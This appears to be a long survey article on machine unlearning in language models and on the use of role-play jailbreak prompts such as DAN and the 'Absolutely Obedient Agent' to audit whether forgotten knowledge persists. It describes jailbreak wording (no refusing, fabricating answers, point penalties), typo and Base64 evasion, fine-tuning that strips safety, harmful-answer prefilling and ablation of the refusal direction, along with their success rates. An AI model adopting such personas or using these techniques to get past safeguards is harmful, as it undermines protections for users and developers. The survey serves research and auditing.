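# Role-play prompts that override refusals, and their use in testing whether language models have forgotten

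## Refusal, persona prompts and machine unlearning

Chat assistants are language models with extra training that makes them answer questions and refuse some of them. A role-play prompt tells such a model to answer as a particular character. If that character always obeys, the model will sometimes answer a question it would otherwise have refused. People trying to get around safety training discovered this first. Since 2024, researchers have also used such prompts to test models that have been trained to forget something. They tell the model to play an obedient agent and check whether the forgotten material comes back. A check on whether a model still holds knowledge its developers wanted removed is called an audit.

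### How a chat model comes to refuse

After its first training on web text (pretraining), a model has no particular habit of refusing. Given a question, it may answer or write five more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Developers then train it to reproduce the assistant's side of sample conversations, including some in which the assistant politely refuses a request that the developer doesn't want it to fulfill. In a further stage, the model writes two replies to one prompt, a person marks the better one, and training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. If the raters prefer a refusal whenever a request is dangerous, the model learns to refuse such requests.

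Neither stage aims to delete what the model learned in pretraining. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, call refusal training the primary safeguard against malicious use and point out that adversarial prompts can bypass it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer what its developers trained it to refuse.

A "refusal" is any reply in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know, whether or not it has the knowledge. The definition includes claims of ignorance because developers can train a model to say "I don't know who that is" in the same way as any other reply, and a user cannot tell the trained reply from an honest one.

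A chat model receives one long text, which usually opens with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users often cannot see) and continues with the conversation. A prefix is any text placed in front of the question. A persona is the character that a prompt assigns, as in "You are a historian", and a prefix that assigns one is a role-play prefix. The obedient-agent prefix (AOA) is a role-play prefix that assigns the "Absolutely Obedient Agent", a character that always follows the user's instructions. Prefixes and personas change only the text that the model has to continue, not its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training.

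### Why anyone wants a model to forget

Some of the demand for machine unlearning is legal. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people ask for their personal data to be erased. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) count this right among the main motives for unlearning research in their survey of the field, *SoK*. Copyright is another motive. The New York Times, for example, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

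One reason to unlearn hazardous knowledge is that a jailbreak may override refusals, so a model that can explain how to make a weapon remains dangerous even if it normally refuses. Li and colleagues argue that unlearned models are safer even after a jailbreak, because they no longer have the knowledge to reveal. Jailbreaks can therefore also test unlearning, since a model that reveals the knowledge when jailbroken does not provide the promised safety.

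The obvious remedy, retraining from scratch without the offending documents, is rarely practical for large models. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) put the pretraining of Llama-2-7B, a small model by industry standards, at more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while their method for making it forget the Harry Potter books took about one. A well-known fact may have entered the model from thousands of documents, and in *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone could find them all. Deletion requests would also keep coming, and each would require another full training run.

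Machine unlearning is the attempt to get the result without the retraining: to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The data it should lose form the forget set, and the data it should keep form the retain set. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, separate two standards. Exact unlearning requires that the unlearned model $f_u$ give every output with the same probability as a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ trained from scratch without the forget set:

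$$p(f_u(x)=y)=p(f_{\text{ref}}(x)=y)\quad\text{for all }(x,y)\text{ in the training data.}$$

Apart from full retraining, the known way to achieve exact unlearning is to divide the data among several models in advance and retrain only those trained on the deleted records. Approximate unlearning requires only that the unlearned model behave like a retrained one within some tolerance. The methods below are all approximate, so someone has to check how closely their results match a retrained model.

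### The training objectives

In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to reply $y$ given question $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the original model, $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. Training minimizes each loss $L$.

**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards, making the correct answers in the forget set less and less probable:

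$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever, and training keeps suppressing answers at nearly full strength after the model has stopped giving them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, named the result catastrophic collapse. In their runs, general performance soon dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish.

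**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set, to hold the rest of the model in place:

$$L_{\text{GD}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

**Negative preference optimization (NPO)**, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as the cure for collapse, also lowers the probability of the correct answer but eases off as it succeeds:

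$$L_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive setting. With $r=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start of training, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1. With $\beta=1$, once the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, the multiplier is about 0.02, so training barely lowers the probability further. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the multiplier approaches 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

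**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** is the standard way of training on comparisons, the stage that teaches chat models much of their refusing. For unlearning, Jin and colleagues made a fabricated answer $y_w$ the preferred reply and the true one $y_l$ the rejected reply, so that the model learns to favour the falsehood:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log r(y_w)-\beta\log r(y_l)\right)\right]$$

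Here $r(y)$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for reply $y$, as in NPO. NPO is this formula without the $y_w$ term, up to a constant factor. When Jin and colleagues used DPO to reward fabrication, updating all the parameters of Llama-3-8B, the model's score on general trivia fell from 53.5 to 25.8.

**Rejection tuning** trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know" while it goes on answering the others:

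$$L_{\text{RT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, drew $y_{\text{idk}}$ from a hundred different wordings of the same admission.

**Keyword replacement** is Eldan and Russinovich's method, and it teaches the model to continue the forgotten text as a stranger to it would. They had a specific complaint about reversed training. Suppose the books contain the words "Hello. My name is" followed by "Harry". Penalising "Harry" there damages the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is" and does little to its knowledge of the plot. Penalising "Ron" as one of Harry's two best friends mostly promotes "Hermione". So they built a harmless substitute for each next word. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, each with a generic stand-in ("Quidditch"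 became "Skyball"), and the original model read the translated text and scored the possible next tokens; call those scores $v_{\text{translated}}$. A second copy of the model, which they had trained further on the books, read the untranslated text and gave scores $v_{\text{reinforced}}$. Tokens that scored higher in the second copy were probably Potter-specific, so the method marks them down:

$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{translated}}-\alpha\,\text{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{translated}}\right)$$

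ReLU keeps positive differences and sets negative ones to zero. The value of $\alpha$ was 5. The top-scoring token in $v_{\text{generic}}$ became the training target for the original sentence. After 120 training steps, the probability that "magic" would follow "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero.

**Representation misdirection (RMU)** works inside the network, scrambling the internal signals that forget-set text produces and leaving those of other text alone:

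$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\right\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|^2$$

The vector $h(x)$ holds the activations at a chosen layer, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far the method pushes the activations along $u$, and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. An earlier form of the method, which Li and colleagues called CUT, computed its direction from persona prompts by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic from those for "You are a novice at" it.

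### What the unlearned models say

These methods are either refusal-based or suppression-based. Refusal-based unlearning trains the model to decline or say "I don't know" when a question touches the forget set. Suppression-based unlearning lowers the probability of the correct answer without teaching the model to refuse. Rejection tuning is refusal-based, and the other six methods are suppression-based.

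Other authors classify these methods differently. Ren and colleagues use "suppression" for a wider class that includes rejection tuning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) sorts twelve methods into three families. It places DPO in the rejection-based family because the preferred reply in its version is a refusal, not a fabrication. An auditor who knows only that a model was trained with DPO therefore can't tell whether it was trained to refuse or to fabricate.

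Carmen Montenegro, an author of historical fiction, exists only in the TOFU dataset. The replies below are made up, but they follow patterns that researchers have observed. Jin and colleagues found that rejection-tuned models usually refuse, while models unlearned with gradient ascent, DPO or NPO tend to answer wrongly. Fan and colleagues print an NPO reply that repeats one meaningless fragment and an RMU reply that is off topic, and Maini and colleagues show a sentence that breaks down into "running running running".

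| Model | Kind of unlearning | Reply when asked what genre she writes in |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | Historical fiction. |
| Rejection tuning | refusal-based | I do not know the answer. |
| DPO towards false answers | suppression-based | She writes romance. |
| Keyword replacement | suppression-based | She writes articles for a local paper. |
| NPO | suppression-based | She writes thrillers; or a repeated fragment. |
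| Gradient ascent, gradient difference | suppression-based | A wrong genre; after more training, "writes writes writes". |
| RMU | suppression-based | Loosely joined words that do not address the question. |

A role-play prompt should matter most for the second row, where the model has learned to refuse, because jailbreaks undo refusals. It is much less clear why playing an obedient character would help a model that outputs "romance".

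### Four test beds

Eldan and Russinovich made **Who's Harry Potter (WHP)** by training Llama-2-7B to unlearn the Harry Potter books. On 300 prompts designed to elicit knowledge of the books, the familiarity score of the completions fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on general benchmarks fell by a few points at most. When the model was asked who Harry Potter is, its answer described him as a British actor, writer and director. But when it was asked for famous fictional schools, its list still included Hogwarts. Because the two researchers did not fully trust their own prompts, they published the model and invited others to attack it. They compared checking whether a model has unlearned something to jailbreaking.

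**TOFU**, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids WHP's problem that nobody knows everything a model has read about Harry Potter. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They trained a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the researchers could also train a comparable model on the retain set alone. This never-trained reference never saw the forget set, so it shows what guessing achieves. None of their four baseline methods did well. With two authors to forget, a statistical test could always distinguish the unlearned model from the reference, and on the larger forget sets the models that came close were no longer usable. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning. Its known weakness,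 which Ren and colleagues note, is that facts learned in a short burst of extra training are separate from the rest of a model's knowledge and easier to control than facts from pretraining.

RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) targets 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, about whom every large model can already answer questions. The person doing the unlearning receives only the model and a target's name, with no forget set. Jin and colleagues wrote 13,131 test items about these people: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarially worded questions, some of which use role-play. Another 11,379 items test neighbouring facts that the model should keep. After unlearning Stephen King, for example, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining* but should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

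**WMDP**, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security through four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions cover precursors to the dangerous material and topics close to it, because publishing the material itself would help people who want to misuse it. Li and colleagues' first version had 4,157 questions; *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives the size of the public dataset as 3,668. Random guessing scores 25 percent. CUT lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on the biology questions and reduced its general-knowledge score by only 1.5 points. Papers such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still use the benchmark, with RMU as the method to outperform.

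Unlike the other three, WMDP is a forced-choice probe. The scorer counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model ranks highest as its answer, so the model cannot decline. This can detect knowledge that a refusal would hide, but it is weak evidence of what the model would write in a free response. On one WMDP question shown by Fan and colleagues, the NPO and RMU models picked the same wrong letter, and neither gave a meaningful reply when asked to answer in words.

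### Scoring an answer, and scoring an audit

Free-text answers need a different metric, and most work on TOFU and RWKU uses ROUGE-L recall. This metric finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the correct answer and the model's reply, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the number of words in the correct answer.

TOFU's stored answer about Montenegro is the ten-word sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A wrong reply that repeats the sentence but ends it in "Romance" matches eight of the words and scores 0.8, while the correct reply "Historical fiction" matches two and scores 0.2. "I do not know the answer" scores 0.1 because it contains the word "the". A reply can therefore score well against a long reference answer by repeating its phrasing. This probably helps to explain why Llama-2-7B scored 0.364 on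 TOFU before it was trained on the dataset's fictional authors; it scored 0.985 afterwards. Chen and colleagues rewrote the TOFU questions to have short answers. Against the reference "Historical fiction", the correct reply scores 1 and the other two score 0.

An audit produces three such scores: $O$ for the original model, $U$ for the unlearned model under plain questions, and $A$ for the unlearned model under the audit method. The recovered share is the part of the loss that the audit brings back:

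$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{A-U}{O-U}$$

If unlearning lowers a model's score from $O = 0.90$ to $U = 0.30$ and a role-play prefix raises it to 0.60, the recovered share is one half. A prefix that makes the answers worse gives a negative share. The share is informative only when $O$ is well above $U$. If unlearning lowered the score by only two points, a chance gain of two points counts as full recovery, and if it left the score unchanged, the share is undefined.

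### Absent or withheld

A low score on plain questions is weak evidence that a model has forgotten something, as Jin and colleagues' results for rejection tuning show. They trained all the parameters of Llama-3-8B to say "I do not know the answer" about a famous person. Its score fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on direct questions, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same people. Most of the knowledge was still in the model, which had learned to decline when the text took the form of a question. NPO lowered the two scores to 21.0 and 33.4, which is better evidence of loss but not proof, since a different prompt might still draw out the knowledge. Fan and colleagues similarly found that refusal-based methods did worse than the other families at lowering accuracy on WMDP, which is multiple choice.

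Ren and colleagues report that no existing framework guarantees that gradient ascent or related methods remove anything from a language model, and they cite a growing number of experiments in which supposedly deleted material resurfaced. They add that not every user of unlearning needs removal. For a company filtering harmful answers, it may be enough that the model does not give them in normal use. A person exercising a legal right to erasure does need removal, as does anyone relying on unlearning to hold after a jailbreak has defeated the model's refusals. These users need to know whether a model that does not answer lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

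## How obedient-agent prompts arose in jailbreak research

### "Do Anything Now"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the end of the year users were sharing ways around its refusals. The best-known prompt told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) credits the DAN series to a 2022 post by a Reddit user called walkerspider. Other users copied the prompt, rewrote it as OpenAI blocked the old wording, and numbered their versions.

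A typical DAN prompt gives the model a new, named identity and contrasts it with ordinary ChatGPT. The character must answer whatever the user asks, regardless of the developer's policies, and may not decline. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the most typical prompt of the original family, which requires the character to make up an answer rather than admit that it can't give one. To enforce these rules, the user warns the model that they will point out any lapse from the role and that the character will lose points each time it refuses.

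The instruction to make things up suited people who wanted entertaining or forbidden text, but it causes problems for auditors because a model that isn't allowed to say "I don't know" will tend to guess.

### Collecting prompts in the wild

Shen and colleagues gathered prompts from 14 sources across Reddit forums, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Users of these sites often tag their posts, so the researchers first filtered by tags such as "Jailbreak" and then checked the extracted prompts by hand. Between December 2022 and December 2023 they found 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 (9.3 percent) were jailbreaks. To check the labels, three people independently sorted 200 prompts of each kind. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement.

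Most of the people posting jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. The average jailbreak prompt was 555 tokens long, 1.5 times as long as an ordinary prompt.

Shen and colleagues compared the prompts' wording pair by pair and grouped similar ones to identify variants. Only 11 of the 131 groups had nine or more members. The original DAN family was the earliest of the 11 and spread the furthest. A later family was more than twice as long, at 934 tokens compared with 426, because it added further tricks such as a pretended "developer mode". Another used two characters, the second of which contradicted whatever the first said. The original family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against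 it.

The best count of how many jailbreaks used role-play comes from *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which examined 78 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts by technique and classed 97 percent as "pretending", a broad category that also includes sham research experiments. The number of attempts they report for each technique implies that 70 of the 78 prompts, about nine in ten, assigned the model a character. These prompts came from one website in early 2023, but Shen and colleagues, who collected many more, also call role-play a common strategy.

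Yi Liu's group suggests, plausibly, that role-play prompts are popular because anyone can write a role. Hiding the request in a translation exercise requires knowing two languages, and imitating an administrator's command requires some knowledge of computing.

### How well the prompts worked

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of use that OpenAI prohibited. They paired each question with each of 55 jailbreak prompts, five from each of the 11 large families, and gave every pair to the model five times. They counted an attempt as successful if the reply answered the question.

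With an average jailbreak prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 68.5 percent of the time. Without one it still answered 41 percent of the questions, because it rarely refused to give legal opinions or write campaign material. The effect is much clearer on questions the model normally refused. On illegal activity, the success rate rose from 5 percent to 52 percent, and the best prompt reached 100 percent. On political lobbying, the rate fell from 97 percent to 90 percent because some of the prompts themselves provoked a refusal. The prompts had less effect on Google's PaLM 2, where the average one added less than three percentage points.

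The table compares these results with those of the two groups led by researchers named Liu. It omits two kinds of request from Yi Liu and colleagues' results because ChatGPT never refused them.

| Study | Jailbreak prompts | Model | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Liu and colleagues | 78 from one website | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% |
| | | GPT-4 | 66% |
| Shen and colleagues | 55 from the largest families | GPT-3.5, March 2023 version | 68.5% |
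| | | GPT-4, March 2023 version | 68.5% |
| | | GPT-3.5, November 2023 version | 10.3% |
| Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues | one hand-written DAN prompt | GPT-3.5, March 2023 version | 0.4% |
| | | Vicuna-7B | 34% |
| | | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2% |

Two tests of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 found success rates of 68.5 and 0.4 percent. The gap is partly due to the questions, since Xiaogeng Liu's group, which found the lower rate, used 520 plainly harmful requests and none about legal opinions or lobbying. It is also partly due to the group's scoring, which counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", even if an answer followed. When GPT-4 judged the replies instead, the rate rose to only 4 percent.

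The choice of prompt probably accounts for much of the remainder. Yi Liu's group tested several versions of DAN on 40 questions, five times each. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of the 200 attempts, version 7.0 in 196 and version 9.0 in all 200. They attributed the older version's lower success rate to OpenAI having learned to block it. A success rate for "DAN" is therefore of little use without the exact wording and the date of the test.

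The sharpest change came with the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. It still answered 42 percent of plain questions, but adding a jailbreak prompt now cut that to 10 percent. With many of these prompts, the model would not even answer what one plus one is. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that responded to the jailbreak text itself. The safeguard seems to have depended heavily on wording, since introducing typos into a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 48 to 86 percent.

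An auditor can run into the same problem. If a role-play prefix triggers a jailbreak defence, the model will refuse questions it would otherwise have answered, and the auditor will find less knowledge than they would have by asking without the prefix.

### An obedient identity trained into a model

The name "absolutely obedient agent" comes from work on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a customer's own examples. In October 2023, OpenAI had recently begun to offer fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it screened uploaded examples for harmful content. That month, Qi, Zeng and colleagues asked in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* whether examples without harmful content could still undo a model's safety training. They borrowed from role-playing jailbreaks to invent a character whose first priority is to follow instructions, and wrote ten examples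 to train the model to adopt that identity. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor a GPT-4 judge flagged any of them.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5. Before the training, the rate was zero for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on the ten obedience examples raised it by up to 87.3 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 in Llama-2-7b-Chat. In a parallel test, training on ten openly harmful examples brought the rates to 88.8 and 50.0 percent. The moderation tools could not detect the obedience examples, which did about as much damage as the harmful ones.

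The damage was also fairly easy to limit. When Qi and colleagues mixed ten examples of safe behaviour into the training data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 87.3 percent to 13.0 percent.

The most important result for the later history of the name is that the instruction to be AOA did not work until the models were trained. Untrained models given the same instruction had a harmfulness rate of zero. Their average scores were 1.00 and 1.02, so they weren't producing milder harmful replies either. The instruction often made them refuse, and Qi and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had built in defences against this kind of role-play.

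Requesting an identity in a prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, whereas training the identity in by fine-tuning produces a new model. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on unrelated data can restore knowledge that unlearning had removed. An auditor who trained obedience into an unlearned model could therefore no longer be sure that its answers reflected the model the developer meant to release. A prompt avoids this problem but is much weaker than fine-tuning.

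Neither has much in common with ordinary role-play except that it gives the model a character. Someone who asks a chatbot to act as a translator or a storyteller doesn't forbid it to refuse. Of the 166 such prompts in one public dataset that Shen and colleagues searched, only two were jailbreaks. But jailbreaks are hard to distinguish from ordinary role-play automatically. When the researchers mapped all their prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks were close to harmless prompts for games and stories, so a filter that blocked role-play would also block many people who only wanted a game.

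### How the name reached unlearning audits

In their 2025 audits of unlearned models, Chen and colleagues use AOA as a plain prompt, with no fine-tuning, and credit it to "Liu et al., 2023". The only 2023 paper by a Liu in their reference list is *AutoDAN*.

*AutoDAN* does not contain the name AOA. The paper presents a search program that starts from a hand-written DAN prompt, generates variations and keeps those most likely to make the model comply. Its closest equivalent to an obedient agent is a prompt used in a control experiment, which replaced the DAN prompt with one of similar length that told the model to be an assistant that responds to all queries. A basic version of the search succeeded on 27 percent of requests to Llama-2-7b-chat when it started from this prompt, compared with 42 percent when it started from DAN. If this prompt were the source of AOA, auditors would have adopted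 the weaker of the two starting points, under a name that the paper doesn't use.

Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning study is a much better fit as the source. The name comes from that study, and Chen and colleagues' description of an agent that follows instructions "without deviation" repeats a phrase from the original AOA instruction. The audit paper's reference list omits the fine-tuning study but includes a 2024 paper with the same first author. This is most likely a citation error, perhaps because the auditors learned the name second-hand.

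The wording also changed. The example that Chen and colleagues print doesn't include the name AOA. It tells the model to imagine being a machine that always obeys, not to refuse, and to answer completely even if the subject is sensitive. These are the parts of a DAN prompt in a much shorter form, without the points and reminders. The paper calls AOA a prefix, but the example places the text after the question.

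"AOA" therefore refers to a type of prompt, not a fixed text. Two audits that both report AOA results may have used different prompts, and the DAN versions show how much wording can matter. Readers need the prompts themselves to compare such results.

AOA failed in its original form, but Qi and colleagues tried it against refusals of harmful requests, which the developers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 had put great effort into training. An unlearned model that says "I don't know" about a fictional novelist usually learned to do so in a short run of extra training on a narrow set of questions, and that habit is probably easier to override. The failure on harmful requests is therefore a poor predictor of how AOA will do in an audit, and success in an audit would not show that it can defeat ordinary safety training.

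### Persona prompts against newer models

Researchers still test DAN, mostly as a familiar point of comparison. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around US crime, tests it alongside attacks ranging from a role as a "diligent and helpful" screenplay writer to systems in which one language model writes and refines prompts against another. *Split Personality Training* (2026) calls DAN an "older jailbreak technique" and pairs it with Policy Puppetry, which the security company HiddenLayer published in 2025.

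That second study shows that open models remained vulnerable, though not to a persona alone. The researchers gave a model a second, "honest" persona that reviews what the main one writes, then tried to defeat this safeguard in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. They counted an attack as successful only if the main model produced harmful content and the reviewer passed it. In 30 attempts directed at the main model alone, the reviewer never failed. When the attacks targeted the reviewer too, Petri, an automated testing tool from Anthropic, succeeded after about four attempts on average. A simple addition to the reviewer's instructions protected it in Qwen but not in Gemma. Because the attackers combined DAN, Policy Puppetry, manual testing and automated search, the result is weak evidence of what DAN would have achieved by itself.

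The best recent evidence on companies' own deployed models is Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that stronger safeguards are pushing attackers towards increasingly complex jailbreaks. This suggests that a simple persona prompt now rarely gets past the best-defended services, but the evidence is indirect because the finding concerns a general trend in jailbreaks.

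Zhu and colleagues mainly studied how much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance. A long, convoluted prompt can distract a model and make its answers worse, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks, using Claude models that have since been superseded. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1 percent of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7 percent at its maximum thinking effort. The strongest known attack on the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations caused almost no loss. They conclude that developers should not count on a jailbreak to make a frontier model less capable.

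The result for the weaker model matters more for unlearning audits, because most of the models they test, such as Llama-2-7B, are far less capable than Haiku 4.5. If the trend extends to these models, a role-play prefix could reduce their accuracy even while it removes their refusals, and the audit would underestimate what they still know. A short prefix should do less harm than an elaborate jailbreak. In all the Claude models, the loss was also smaller on tasks that required recalling facts, as most unlearning tests do, than on tasks that required reasoning.

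## Why taking on a role can suppress a refusal

On some models, a role-play prefix turns most refusals into answers, even though it contains no information about the subject of the question. Researchers have looked for the cause in the goals of training, the opening words of the reply, the network's activations and the character the model plays. These explanations overlap, but they don't all predict the same thing for an unlearned model.

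### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that safety training fails in two ways. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a chat model for predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a jailbreak can make refusing conflict with the first two. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

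Wei and colleagues class the DAN prompt as a case of competing objectives. Its many detailed rules for playing the character exploit the model's training to follow instructions. It also requires replies to open with the character's name, which exploits pretraining. In ordinary text, a speaker's label is followed by that speaker's words, so the model is more likely to continue as the character than to refuse.

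They tested such instructions separately on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. GPT-4 answered 3 percent of the requests when asked plainly. Telling it to begin with an enthusiastic acceptance raised this to 22 percent, while telling it to begin with "Hello!" raised it only to 6 percent. Rules against apologies and common refusal words raised it to 25 percent, and reversing those rules lowered it to zero. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, although the gap between 22 and 6 percent is only five of the 32 requests.

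Their clearest case of mismatched generalization uses Base64 rather than a role. Base64 is a standard encoding that turns text into what looks like random letters and digits. When they wrote the requests in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34 percent of them and Claude v1.3 answered 38 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't read them.

Role-play probably involves both failures. AIM, a popular role-play prompt, worked on 97 percent of the requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75 percent of those to GPT-4, but on none of those to Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and the model refused even a harmless question asked through these prompts. If such training can block AIM, then AIM presumably worked on the GPT models partly because their safety training had covered too little role-play. Placement also mattered, since a role called Evil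 Confidant never worked on GPT-4 in the user's message but worked on 53 percent of requests in the system prompt.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, so their evidence for both failures is indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for such failures were not sufficiently understood.

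### Shallow alignment

Xiangyu Qi, who led the fine-tuning study that introduced AOA, later worked with another group on where in a reply safety training has its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from. They took 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer, and measured at every token of the answer how far the two models' predictions differed:

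$$D_k=D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $k$. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when both models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ more. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in both the Llama and Gemma models. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the pretrained model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

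Two further tests support their reading. Llama-2-7B without any safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the instructions. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent, so a few words of refusal had nearly the same effect as safety training. In the second test, they started the chat models' replies with the opening of a harmful answer. As they supplied more tokens, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

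Ordinary training makes this outcome likely. The sample refusals that people write refuse from the first word, and none start to comply and then stop. Later, training rewards or penalises the model's own replies, but a model that always opens with a refusal almost never starts to comply, so it has little chance to learn to recover from a bad start.

Qi and colleagues did not test role-play, so extending their results to it is an inference. A role that dictates the opening phrase, as DAN does, comes close to supplying the first tokens directly. Wei and colleagues' result with "Hello!" is consistent with this explanation, because a model that opens with a greeting can still refuse in the next sentence. The explanation is weaker for a role that only describes an obedient character. That description would have to make the character unlikely to open with a refusal, and the measurements above don't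 show whether it does.

### The refusal direction

Inside the network, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, which each layer reads and adds to. Researchers treat the list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to concepts or behaviours. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one for refusal by subtracting one average from another:

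$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}x(t)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}x(t)$$

$H$ is a set of 128 harmful instructions, $B$ is a set of 128 harmless ones, and $x(t)$ is the vector of activations for instruction $t$ at one layer and one token. The token comes from the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's request from the reply. The layer and token are the ones that worked best in each model.

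To remove the direction, they replaced every activation $x$ with $x-\hat r\hat r^{\top}x$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. They tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but largely stopped refusing when the direction was removed. Adding $r$ made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to give three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

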